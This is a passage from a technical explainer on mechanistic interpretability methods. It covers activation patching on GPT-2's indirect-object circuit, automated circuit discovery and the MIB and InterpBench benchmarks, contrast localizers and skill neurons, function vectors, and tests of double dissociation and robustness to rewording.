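| Previous token | The word after the first "John" | Carries over the information that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token | The second "John" | Finds the first "John" and passes on its position |
| Induction | The second "John" | Does the same, using the output of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | The last word | Steers the name movers away from "John" |
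| Name mover | The last word | Attends to the remaining name and copies it to the output |
| Negative name mover | The last word | Lowers the logit of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | The last word | Copies the name if the name movers are missing |

Faithfulness measures how closely a circuit alone reproduces the behaviour of the whole model. Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside the circuit by replacing its output with its average over the prompts with three unrelated names. The logit difference was then about 3.10, which is 87% of the full model's 3.56. An average over ordinary IOI sentences would have left in useful information, since they all contain a repeated name. They averaged separately for each template because the same position may hold a noun in one template and a verb in another.

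Wang and colleagues measured the 87% with all the MLP layers in place, and the model can't do the task without the MLPs after the first layer, so the 26 heads don't do the task alone. The 87% also doesn't show that the circuit is complete, because a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads was about as faithful as the full one. Those backup heads took over when the team knocked out all three name movers, so the logit difference fell by only 5%. The team also searched for groups of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the whole model differently, and found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly the size of the original effect. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tested longer sentences and showed that the 87% applies only to sentences like those in the 15 templates.

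### What each corruption can reveal

Patching can reveal a component only if its activity differs between the two prompts. If the activity is the same, copying it changes nothing, however important the component is. Here are three ways to corrupt the IOI sentence:

| Corrupted prompt | Information it removes | What patching can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the other name: "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" | Which name appears twice | Work done before the second clause, and anything that only registers that *some* name appears twice |
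| Replace all names: "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to" | Who the people are, and the fact that one name appears twice | Anything that responds to the sentence pattern, or that predicts a name of any kind |
| Replace the whole sentence: "After the rain had finally stopped, the bus drove slowly over the old" | All of this, plus the sentence pattern | Heads whose output only helps in an IOI sentence, if the researcher copies clean activity into the corrupted run |

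Changing which name is repeated leaves the first clause the same in both prompts. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its activity during that clause is also the same. The previous token heads do their part of the task there, at the word after the first "John", so comparing these two prompts can't reveal their contribution.

Replacing all the names reveals more of the circuit but doesn't show what each head contributes. The results can include both a head that carries the name "Mary" and a head that detects a repeated name, without distinguishing them. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend small changes for exploring what each component does and broad changes for confirming a finished circuit.

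If the corrupted prompt is an entirely different sentence, copying its activity into the clean run disrupts much more than indirect object identification (IOI). This can flag heads that handle English grammar or predict that somebody will receive the drink. Copying clean activity into the corrupted run can miss heads that matter for IOI, as in the Nobel example. An S-inhibition head's signal to avoid the second word in the text is no use in a sentence about a bus. The logit difference also hides some components, because a head that raises the logits of all names equally doesn't change the difference between the logits for Mary and John.

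Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, measured how much the corruption matters. They copied clean activity into corrupted runs, one head at a time, and averaged over 500 sentences. A head counted as found if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average head's. One corruption repeated the other name. The other changed the first two names and kept the third, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, John gave a drink to". These are the heads they found, out of the main ones of each type:

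| Type of head | Other name repeated | First two names changed |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Negative name mover | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| S-inhibition | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Induction | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Duplicate token | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

A researcher who used only the second corruption would conclude that GPT-2 solves the task with a few heads that copy names, and would miss how the model selects which name to copy.

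The S-inhibition heads' activity must differ in the second pair too, since "John" no longer appears twice. These heads probably went undetected because restoring their signal steers the name movers to the position where "Mary" was, which now holds "Bob". A difference in activity is therefore necessary for finding a head but not sufficient. Detection also depends on the cut-off for effect size. The name movers attend to different names in the first pair, but two of them had effects too small to count.

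Wang and colleagues used this selectivity to find out what the duplicate token and induction heads pass on. They replaced these heads' output with output from sentences that implied a different position for the repeated name. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. When the replacement output came from sentences with different names in the same positions, the reduction was less than 8% as large. So these heads mainly pass on the position of the earlier name rather than the name itself, which no single corruption could have shown.

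Some studies corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the numbers that represent a word, which saves writing a second prompt. Zhang and Nanda advise against this where a real word can be substituted instead. On clean IOI sentences, the name mover heads put 58% of their attention on the right name. With noise added to the second "John", they put 26% on "Mary" and 21% on "John", a split that neither ordinary prompt produces. Noise also made one duplicate token head appear to hurt the model's performance, although it normally helps. In a test of factual recall, noise made the middle MLP layers look two to five times as important as real substitutes did. Substitute words need to have the same number of tokens as the words they replace, so that the two prompts line up token by token.

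### Automated methods and the mix of templates

Finding the IOI circuit took a lot of manual work, and several programs now automate the search. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) describe the main ones in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*. ACDC starts with every connection in the model and tries removing them one by one. It leaves a connection out if the result on the task stays within a set tolerance. This is slow because each connection needs its own run.

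Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every connection at once. For a connection from component u to component v, its score is

score = (u's clean activity − u's corrupted activity) × (sensitivity of the result to v's input)

The change in u's activity and the sensitivity are both lists of numbers, so the program multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products. The sensitivity is a gradient, the rate at which the logit difference changes when v's input changes slightly. If u's activity is the same in both prompts, the change is zero and so is the score. EAP, like patching by hand, therefore can't find a component that the pair holds constant. A variant, EAP-IG, makes the estimate more accurate by averaging the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean activity.

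ACDC and EAP normally average over a dataset, so their circuits depend on how often each template occurs in it. Suppose a connection has an effect of 0.40 in one template and none in another, and the program keeps connections with an average effect above 0.10. If the two templates are equally common, the average is 0.20 and the connection enters the circuit. If the first template supplies only a fifth of the sentences, the average is 0.08 and the connection drops out, although the model has not changed. Effects of 0.30 and −0.30 in two equally common templates would average to zero. Computing the scores for each template separately reveals both problems with almost no extra computation.

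Seth and colleagues think the main obstacle to using these methods on new tasks is getting prompt pairs. IOI sentences are easy to corrupt, but a spreadsheet of ordinary questions and answers doesn't include corrupted prompts to pair with the clean ones. Their library can help create them, and it includes two methods that need only clean prompts.

### MIB: comparing methods on fixed pairs

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate skills, with four tasks and a fixed set of corrupted prompts, which they call counterfactuals. The benchmark uses GPT-2 small and three newer open models: Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B.

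| Task | Example | Ways to build the counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | A sentence about Nick and John at a car dealership that ends with "Nick offered a nail to" | Eight kinds, which swap names, replace them, or do both |
| Arithmetic | "The sum of 27 and 64 is:" | New numbers, one changed digit, or a change in whether a digit carries |
| Multiple choice about a stated colour | "Salmon meat is pink. What color is salmon meat?" with four options | A new object, colour, answer position or set of letters |
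| ARC, school science questions | Four-option questions from an existing test | New answer letters or a new order of options |

To find IOI circuits, Mueller and colleagues replace only the third name, so that Bob offers the nail. They call this the ABC counterfactual, but Wang and colleagues used the same letters for prompts in which all three names are new. Anyone comparing the two studies could easily miss this difference. It matters because the first clause of the counterfactual still contains the original names in Mueller's version but not in Wang's. Mueller and colleagues say that the counterfactual largely defines the task.

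They also define faithfulness differently:

faithfulness = (circuit − empty circuit) / (whole model − empty circuit)

Each term is a logit difference, and the empty circuit is the model with every component ablated. Suppose the whole model scores 3, the circuit 2.4, and the empty circuit −3, because all its activity comes from a prompt with the opposite answer. Faithfulness is then 5.4 / 6 = 0.90. Dividing the circuit's score by the model's, as Wang and colleagues did, would give 2.4 / 3 = 0.80. Seth and colleagues cite an earlier finding that changing the kind of ablation can reverse the ranking of two methods.

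Since a larger circuit is usually more faithful, MIB tests each method at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. It then reports the average distance from perfect faithfulness, where 0 is best. These are some of the results:

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 | Harder ARC questions, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
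| EAP, average activity | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| EAP, counterfactual activity | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, counterfactual activity | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Patching every connection in turn | 0.02 | 0.49 | Too slow | Too slow |

EAP-IG did best overall. EAP usually did better with counterfactuals than with averages, but the final test also used counterfactuals, which favours methods that had used them in the search. Patching every connection did badly on Qwen-2.5, although it should be more accurate than any estimate. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because the method is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples, and because it tests connections one at a time, which may not predict the effect of removing many together.

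The circuits the methods found fit the models much better than random circuits did on every task, so they capture something about how the models work. The fit was worse on the harder science questions, which were the closest of the four tasks to ordinary use.

The second half of MIB tests whether a method can find one step of a calculation. For "17 + 25", a model that adds as schoolchildren do has to carry a one. The counterfactual "30 + 47" has no carry. If a researcher copies only the carry value (zero) from the second sum into the first, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. At the best layer, the best method made Llama-3.1 give the predicted answer 66% of the time, and no method exceeded 46% for Gemma-2. Several methods reached 98% or more when the step to find was the chosen answer in the easier ARC questions. The low figures for the carry could mean that the methods failed to isolate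 it, or that these models don't add in this way.

### Four corruptions for a deduction task

Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, applied patching to models that write out their reasoning. Their generator makes puzzles with letters for facts and numbered rules for combining them. The prompt shows solved examples in a compact notation, and the model has to solve a new puzzle in the same way. Nguyen and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Phi-4 and two Qwen3 models, and found that most of the models' uncertainty arose at three decisions: which fact to use next, whether to add another, and which rule to apply. They built a corruption for each decision and one for the overall strategy:

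| What the corruption changes | What it is meant to locate |
|---|---|
| A fact that the solution uses | Choosing the next fact |
| The conditions of two rules, so that a different number of facts is needed | Deciding whether to add another fact |
| The condition of a rule that the solution uses | Choosing the rule |
| The order in which the solved examples explore the puzzle | Following the strategy in the examples |

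For each prompt pair, the researchers patched heads at the changed text and just before the decision. An effect at the changed text suggests that a head reads the information, and an effect just before the decision suggests that it contributes to the choice. The heads that read the information were mostly in earlier layers. In Llama, restoring one head raised the probability of the right rule by over 30 percentage points.

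The team then set the most important heads to zero and measured how many reasoning steps the models still got right. Removing the heads for all three decisions, about 3% of the total, reduced accuracy on the puzzles almost to zero, far lower than removing random heads did. Scores also fell sharply on two existing deduction tests, ProntoQA and ProofWriter. Phi-4 scored 44.6% on ProntoQA, which has two possible answers, and 29.2% on ProofWriter, which has three. Both scores are close to what guessing would give.

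This is good evidence that the heads matter for more than the generated puzzles, but weaker evidence that they are specific to deduction. Removing all of them also lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, by much more than removing the same number of random heads did. All the deduction tests used the same compact notation, so some of the heads may handle the notation instead of the logic. The models kept writing in the right format after losing the heads, which counts against the simplest version of that explanation. Replacing each head's output with its average instead of zero would have made the test fairer, because setting a head to zero can disrupt later layers for reasons unrelated to its role.

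### InterpBench: models with a known circuit

Faithfulness measures whether a circuit reproduces a model's answers, but researchers can't check whether a method found the right circuit in an ordinary model because nobody knows what that circuit is. *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by training 86 small transformers to use prescribed circuits. For 85 of them, the circuit comes from a short computer program, and the other uses a simplified version of the IOI circuit.

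The training has three requirements. The model has to give the right answers. When the researchers copy activity from another input into a component of the circuit, the model's answer has to change exactly as the program's does after the same swap. When they do this to a component outside the circuit, the answer must not change. Gupta and colleagues added the last requirement because models trained without it often did part of the calculation outside the intended circuit. They trained their 16 main models until all the swaps gave the required result on a separate set of inputs.

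On these 16 models, ACDC outperformed an older method that learns which components to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). Earlier work on ordinary models had not settled which of the two was better. EAP-IG was competitive with ACDC, and plain EAP did poorly.

Mueller and colleagues trained their own IOI model in this way and added it to MIB. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a random connection from the true circuit above a random one from outside it, so 0.5 is chance:

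| Method | Score on the model with a known circuit |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG, gradients averaged within each layer | 0.81 |
| EAP, average activity | 0.78 |
| EAP, counterfactual activity | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, the version in the earlier table | 0.71 |
| Random circuits | 0.44 |
| Patching every connection in turn | 0.28 |

This order is quite different from the one for GPT-2, where patching every connection gave the most faithful circuits and EAP with average activity did much worse than EAP with counterfactuals. The small differences may be chance because there was only one trained model, but in that model patching every connection did worse than random circuits. So a method can produce very faithful circuits in one model and fail to identify the true connections in another, and faithfulness alone would not reveal the failure.

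A method that works on InterpBench may not work on ordinary models. Gupta and colleagues show that the weights of InterpBench's models look more like those of ordinary networks than the weights of models compiled directly from a program do. But InterpBench's models are tiny, each does a single task, and they are trained to keep parts outside the circuit from affecting the answer. GPT-2 small, by contrast, has eight backup heads that take over when others fail, and components in larger models take part in many tasks at once. The method could therefore miss backup heads or confuse two skills that share a head.

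### Pairs for the box dataset

A clean prompt for the box dataset could be "The apple and the pear are in the red box. Ann moves the apple to the blue box. The apple is in the", with the answer "blue". There are at least three ways to corrupt it:

- Changing the destination to "the green box" traces the name of the box. It will also pick up a head that just copies the last box in the text.
- Changing the question to "The pear is in the" makes the answer "red". The story stays the same word for word, so patching can't reveal anything the model does while reading it, even if it works out where every object is at that point.
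- Changing the move to "Ann moves the pear" also makes the answer "red". Both boxes stay where they were in the text, so a head that copies the last box does much the same in both prompts and largely drops out.

The last pair is the best for finding heads that track objects, and the other two help show what information each of those heads carries. Before patching, the researcher should check that the model answers both prompts correctly. A model that always names the last box will answer "blue" to both prompts in the last pair, leaving little or no difference between its answers to trace.

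## Choosing the control condition and the form of the prompt

Activation patching compares each prompt with a nearly identical one. A simpler approach is to compare two sets of prompts, one that requires the skill and a control set that doesn't. Researchers then attribute the skill to the units that respond more to the skill items, or whose activity predicts the right label. But those units may instead be responding to another difference between the sets, such as topic or text length. The result can also depend on how the prompt presents the task.

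### Localizers from brain imaging

Neuroscientists call this kind of comparison a contrast localizer. To find a person's language areas, they scan the brain while the person reads sentences and then lists of made-up words, and keep the areas that respond more to the sentences (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025, *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*). The person looks at letters in both conditions, so the comparison cancels out the brain activity that looking at letters causes.

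Another localizer is for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe, want or feel. Its skill items are false-belief stories. In one, Sam leaves his phone on a shelf, his sister moves it while he is out, and the question is where Sam will look. The control items are false-photograph stories, in which a picture shows a tree that somebody has since cut down. Both kinds of story require the reader to keep an outdated version of the facts separate from the current one, but only the false-belief stories involve what someone thinks.

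The method is easy to apply to a language model:

1. Run the model on every item and save the activity of each unit. Here a unit is one of the numbers in a layer's output, averaged over the tokens of the item.
2. Calculate how clearly each unit separates the two sets, using the formula below.
3. Keep the units with the highest values, for example the top 1%.
4. Set those units to zero and test the model again.

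The usual measure is the t-statistic:

t = (mean on skill items − mean on control items) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the unit's activity in the two sets, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of items. Suppose a unit averages 2.0 on ten false-belief stories and 1.2 on ten false-photograph stories, with a standard deviation of 0.8 in each. Then t is about 2.2. With so few stories, about 1% of units would have an even higher t, above 2.55, by chance alone. Llama-3.1-8B has 131,072 units, so a rule that keeps the top 1% will always return about 1,311 of them, even if none is related to beliefs.

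A reliable difference can still have the wrong cause:

| Skill items and control items | Intended difference | What else differs |
|---|---|---|
| False-belief and false-photograph stories | Reasoning about a mind | People's names, and verbs such as "thinks" |
| Hard and easy sums, written out in words | Mental effort | The size of the numbers and the length of the text |
| Box stories and encyclopedia passages | Tracking objects | Topic, sentence structure and whether there is a question |

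A control can also be too similar to the skill items. Hard and easy sums both require addition, so a unit that adds equally well in both has a t-value near zero, and the localizer misses it.

### A test on 16 models

AlKhamissi and colleagues used a localizer to find language-model units whose removal damaged performance on language tasks, but their results for reasoning were mixed. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues then tested the reasoning localizers in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (August 2025), using 16 models with 3 to 90 billion parameters, 5 of which also process images.

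For theory of mind, they used ten false-belief and ten false-photograph stories. For mathematics, they used 100 hard sums with numbers from 100 to 200 and 100 easy ones with numbers from 1 to 20. They set the top 1% of units to zero and tested the models on three existing theory-of-mind tests and three tests of mathematics or reasoning about images. For comparison, they also zeroed the 1% of units with the lowest t-values and, in 15 separate draws, a random 1%.

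Removing the top units did not lower scores significantly more than removing the comparison units on any of the six tests. On MATH, a set of competition problems, removing the bottom units lowered scores significantly more than removing either the top units or random ones. Removing the units chosen with sums also lowered scores on all three theory-of-mind tests more than removing the units chosen with false-belief stories did.

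Jamaa and colleagues conclude that these localizers may not find the units that cause the behaviour, and they recommend larger and more varied sets of items. Their results do cast doubt on the localizers, but the comparison with the bottom units is weaker evidence than it seems. The bottom units have large negative t-values, which means that they respond more to the *control* items, although the paper describes them as the least active. For mathematics, these units respond more to easy sums, and a model may well need them for MATH.

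The number of items may explain part of the theory-of-mind result. Twenty stories give much noisier t-values than 200 sums, so the units chosen using the stories may have been closer to random. Setting units to zero is also a crude test, as Hanna and colleagues point out.

### Neurons that predict the label

Researchers can also look for neurons whose activity predicts the right label, instead of comparing two sets of items. In *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022) did this with RoBERTa, a 2019 model, on seven classification tasks, including deciding whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative.

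Wang and colleagues first added a few trainable tokens to the input and adjusted them until the model did the task well, leaving the model unchanged. They then calculated each neuron's average activity at those tokens. If activity above the average corresponded to one label and activity below it to the other, the neuron could serve as a classifier. The best single neuron labelled 91.6% of the film reviews correctly, almost as many as the whole model (91.8%). They called such neurons skill neurons.

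A neuron can predict the label without helping to produce the answer, so the researchers also added random noise to the neurons' activity. Noise in the skill neurons reduced accuracy at judging the sentiment of tweets much more than noise in random neurons did. Skill neurons from the other two sentiment tasks also mattered more for tweets than those from tasks about topics or logical relations. The top neuron for film reviews did not respond mainly to emotional words, which is evidence that it was not simply detecting them. These are good controls, but the experiments covered only classification tasks on one small model.

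Even when a neuron predicts the label and affects the answer, it may be one of many that would do equally well. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) checked an earlier claim that a few neurons can be used to detect when a model is making up an answer. They compared questions that Gemma 3 4B got right ten times out of ten with questions that it always got wrong. A statistical method that keeps as few neurons as possible selected between 4 and 10 of the model's 348,160, depending on the set of questions. On biomedical questions, 8 neurons separated the two groups almost perfectly (an AUC of 0.974, where 0.5 is chance).

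But 19 of the 22 neurons selected across three sets of questions correlated above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the method left out. A version of the method that spreads weight over similar neurons ranked mostly different neurons at the top, and no neuron appeared in the selections for all three sets. The method had apparently picked a few neurons from large groups of similar ones.

The evidence that these neurons affect the answers is also weak. On general trivia, switching off the selected neurons lowered accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, just one percentage point below the 48.2% that resulted from switching off random neurons in the same layers. The paper reports a significant effect beyond the random baseline, but its significance test compares the model with the selected neurons switched off only to the intact model.

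Choosing questions that a model always gets wrong probably also selects for more obscure subjects, so a neuron that responds to rare names could predict errors without having any role in making things up.

### Better controls for theory of mind

In *On Emergent Social World Models* (February 2026), Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues used localizers with stronger controls to test whether language models use the same internal mechanisms for theory of mind and for pragmatics (working out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words, as with irony). They call this the functional integration hypothesis, and they call the alternative, that each uses separate mechanisms, functional specialization.

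They had GPT-5 write 1,400 items modelled on ones from brain-imaging studies. Some of the control items match the skill items almost exactly. In one pair, Nora means to offer Ben half of 20 euros, but a glitch changes her offer to 1 euro and he rejects it. The skill question asks what Ben believes about Nora, and the control question asks how much money he will have. Both items use the same story word for word, so its topic and length can't explain a difference in activity.

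Other skill items have several control conditions. For these, Tsvilodub and colleagues also tried a stricter rule that scores each unit by its *lowest* t-value over all the comparisons:

score = min(t against control 1, t against control 2, …)

Suppose a unit has t = 6 against descriptions of scenery and t = 0.4 against false-photograph stories. The strict rule uses the lower value, 0.4, as the unit's score and leaves it out. Pooling all the control items could have led to its selection. In practice, removing the units chosen by the strict rule had about the same effect as removing those chosen by pooling, and the strict rule's choices held up less well on new items.

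The team set up to 1% of the units to zero in 20 models. As a control, they removed the same number of units with t-values closest to zero, which avoids the problem with the bottom units in the 2025 test. Averaged over all models and localizers, these were the results:

| Prediction of the integration hypothesis | Supported? |
|---|---|
| Removing the theory-of-mind units lowers theory-of-mind scores | Yes |
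| It lowers them more than removing the control units does | Yes |
| It lowers pragmatics scores | Yes |
| It lowers them more than removing the control units does | Yes |
| It doesn't lower scores on two general language tests | Yes |
| It affects pragmatics more than general language | No |

Tsvilodub and colleagues call this "suggestive evidence" for functional integration, which is about as strong a claim as the results support. On the scale of their statistical model, removing the theory-of-mind units lowered theory-of-mind performance by 0.25, but only by 0.06 more than removing the control units did. About three quarters of the drop therefore came from removing that many units, regardless of which ones. For pragmatics, the drop was 0.30, only 0.07 more than with the control units. General language performance fell by an estimated 0.13, with a range from a gain of 0.10 to a drop of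 0.35, so it may have suffered as well.

Removing the theory-of-mind units also affected a test of entity tracking, the skill in the box dataset, about as much as it affected theory of mind and pragmatics. This makes sense, since a model can't work out where Sam will look for his phone without keeping track of where it has been. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that theory of mind and pragmatics may both rely on entity tracking. If so, some of the shared units may not be specifically social.

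### Function vectors: when the form of the prompt changes the result

Prompts commonly tell a model what to do either by showing examples ("Japan: Tokyo, Chile: Santiago, Egypt:") or by giving an instruction ("Name the capital of this country. Egypt:"). A researcher might expect the same attention heads to contribute to the answer "Cairo" in both cases.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, developed a way to find the heads that carry information about which task to do. Their control prompts contain the same examples with the answers shuffled, so that Japan might go with Santiago. This keeps the words and the format but removes the rule. The method has four steps:

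1. Average each head's output over many prompts with correct examples of the task.
2. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
3. Repeat this for every head and many tasks, and keep the heads with the largest average effect.
4. Add up the average outputs of those heads for one task.

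The total is a function vector, a pattern of activity that makes a model perform the task. Todd and colleagues added it to a middle layer of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, while the model read a single word with no examples or instruction. Average accuracy on six tasks, such as naming capitals and giving opposites, rose from 5.5% to 57.5%. The model could handle these tasks and words when it saw ten examples.

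Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extended the method to instructions in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* Instructions contain no answers to shuffle, so they used three other controls: strings of tokens about as probable as the instruction, passages from Wikipedia, and instructions for other tasks. Instructions for other tasks also give the model a task to do, so this control helps isolate the heads that represent which task it is. The other two controls also pick up heads that only respond to the presence of a task. The selected heads did not differ much between the controls, and the researchers averaged the results.

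They used about 50 simple tasks and took the top 20 attention heads for each form of prompt, examples or instructions. The two sets shared only 7 heads in Llama-3.2-3B and 4 in Llama-3.1-8B. Two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one on average, so the overlap isn't due to chance. But a researcher who used only examples and reported "the heads for naming capitals" would have missed most of the top heads for instructions. A more accurate description would be "the heads that carry the task when the prompt shows examples of it".

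The small overlap doesn't prove that the model represents the task in two separate ways. The top heads had weaker effects for instructions, which suggests that the effect is spread over more heads, so a cut-off at 20 would leave out many that contribute. The control prompts also differed between the two forms, so they may account for some of the mismatch. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that their method could miss a common representation.

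The heads were also partly interchangeable. Davidson and colleagues selected heads using instructions, then built function vectors from the activity of those heads on prompts with examples. These vectors mostly worked better than the reverse combination, which used heads selected with examples and their activity on instructions, though less well than vectors whose heads and activity came from the same form of prompt. Vectors built from unrelated heads did no better than adding no vector.

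### Random units and the size of the removed set

Random units are a useful comparison because removing any large set can harm a model. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, used a localizer to find units that matter for grammar and measured the effect of removing them on BLiMP scores:

| Share of units removed | Drop with chosen units | Average drop with random units |
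|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.34% | 0.97% |
| 5% | 15.17% | 12.72% |

The chosen units did more than five times as much damage as random ones with the smaller set, but almost the same amount with the larger set. Without the random comparison, a researcher could have taken 15.17% as the stronger evidence. It is best to test several sizes and draw the random units from the same layers as the chosen ones.

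A random-unit control can also undermine a more striking result. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) compared the errors of deliberately damaged models with those of people who have aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. Disturbing random units reproduced the overall pattern of human errors just as well as disturbing units chosen with a localizer. The match therefore doesn't show that the chosen units have a special role in naming.

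### Double dissociation

Suppose removing a set of units lowers object tracking by 30 points and arithmetic by 3. The units may be specific to tracking, or tracking may simply be the more fragile skill, which suffers more from any damage. To tell these apart, a researcher needs a second set of units with the opposite effect. Neuroscientists call this a double dissociation: removing set A harms skill A but not skill B, and removing set B harms skill B but not skill A. Here is an illustrative result:

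| Units removed | Object tracking | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 85% |
| Set A, chosen for tracking | 60% | 82% |
| Set B, chosen for arithmetic | 87% | 55% |
| Random units, same number and layers | 88% | 83% |

The selectivity of each set is the damage to its own skill minus the damage to the other:

selectivity of A = (90 − 60) − (85 − 82) = 27

selectivity of B = (85 − 55) − (90 − 87) = 27

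Both selectivities need to be clearly above zero, and removing either set should damage the other skill no more than removing random units does. Adding the two selectivities can hide a failure. If removing set B had lowered tracking to 50%, its selectivity would be 30 − 40 = −10. The sum would still be 17, even though the "arithmetic" units mattered more for tracking than for arithmetic.

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, looked for separate Chinese and English neurons in 17 models. The sum of the two selectivities was significantly positive in all 17, but only 5 showed a full double dissociation. In Llama-3.1-70B, the Chinese neurons had a selectivity of 8.8 and the English ones −4.2, so removing the "English" neurons hurt Chinese more than English.

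The results also depended on how neurons were ranked. Wu and colleagues first ranked them by their estimated effect on the model's predictions, and Chinese selectivity was significant in all nine models tested. When they ranked neurons by how much more active they were for one language, Chinese selectivity was significant in seven models, as was English selectivity. The two rankings can differ because a neuron can be very active without having much influence on the output.

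The best evidence for separate sets of units comes from Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They used 46 tasks and six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Instead of comparing skill items with unrelated controls, they used pairs such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16", which have the same length and format but different answers. They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the answer, and then replaced the activity of the top 0.1% for one task with its values from the other item in each pair. These are the average drops in accuracy on other tasks, in percentage points:

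| Source of the neurons | Number of tasks | Drop on tasks of the same kind | Drop on other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 20.4 | Under 0.5 |
| Mathematics, logic and code | 20 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Overall, the average damage was 25.9 points for tasks of the same kind and 2.5 for others. The first figure depends heavily on the mix of tasks. Mathematics, logic and code make up 380 of the 580 same-kind pairs, and some of these tasks are closely related, such as sums in digits and the same type of sum in words. If each of the four kinds counted equally, the average would be about 19 points, still far more than the damage to other kinds of task.

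Shared vocabulary could explain some of the grouping, since the social tasks all mention people and feelings. Han and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with GPT-2, which can represent such words but can't do the reasoning tasks. The analysis separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning, so vocabulary probably doesn't explain the whole result, although GPT-2 is also much smaller than the other models.

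These results look very different from those of the 2025 test, where disabling units chosen with sums harmed theory of mind more than disabling units chosen with stories. Han and colleagues used closely matched pairs, more varied tasks, a smaller set of units and a ranking based on effects instead of activity, so it isn't clear which change mattered most. Setting units to zero is probably not the main reason for the difference, because Han and colleagues got similar results when they also tried it.

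Failing to find a double dissociation doesn't prove that two skills are the same. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, trained small networks on artificial tasks that used separate parts of the input. In some networks they could remove one task and keep the other, but in others the two were entangled in the same neurons. The outcome depended on the network's random starting values.

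### Controls for the box dataset

For the box dataset, a good skill item is a question about where the apple is after somebody has moved it. Two of the changes suggested for patching, asking about the pear instead and having somebody move the pear, also work as controls. A third control can be an arithmetic problem of similar difficulty in a text of the same length, to detect units that respond to any hard question.

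The researcher can use half of the stories to choose units and the other half to test the effect of removing them. The same test should be run on 15 or 20 random sets of units from the same layers for comparison. Arithmetic is a reasonable second skill for the double dissociation, as long as the model does about equally well on both tasks before units are removed. Repeating the search with worked examples in the prompt, then with only an instruction, will show which units depend on how the prompt presents the task.

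## Testing whether a circuit survives a change of wording or vocabulary

When researchers reword their prompts, a search for the circuit behind a skill often returns different connections. The model may be doing the task in another way, or it may have several ways to reach the same result, and the search happened to keep a different one. Comparing the two lists of connections can't distinguish these explanations. Researchers can usually do so by running the old circuit on the new prompts, although that test can also mislead.

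### Repeating the other name

Wang and colleagues explained indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small as a simple rule: find the names, discard any that appear twice, and output the one that is left. Nainani and colleagues wrote prompts on which this rule should fail:

- **Original:** "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to"
- **Double:** the same as the original, except that "Mary was happy" follows the first clause and "John gave a drink to" is a separate sentence
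- **Triple:** the same as the double prompt, with "Mary sat on a bench" before the last sentence

The right answer is always "Mary". In the double prompt both names appear twice, so the rule leaves nobody. In the triple prompt Mary is the most repeated name, so a circuit that suppresses repeated names should answer "John". These are the average logit differences between Mary and John on 200 prompts of each kind:

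| Prompts | Whole model | Circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Double | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Triple | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The whole model does worse on the new prompts, but the circuit does about as well as before. Faithfulness here is the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's. It should be 1, so 2.586 is a much worse match than 0.895.

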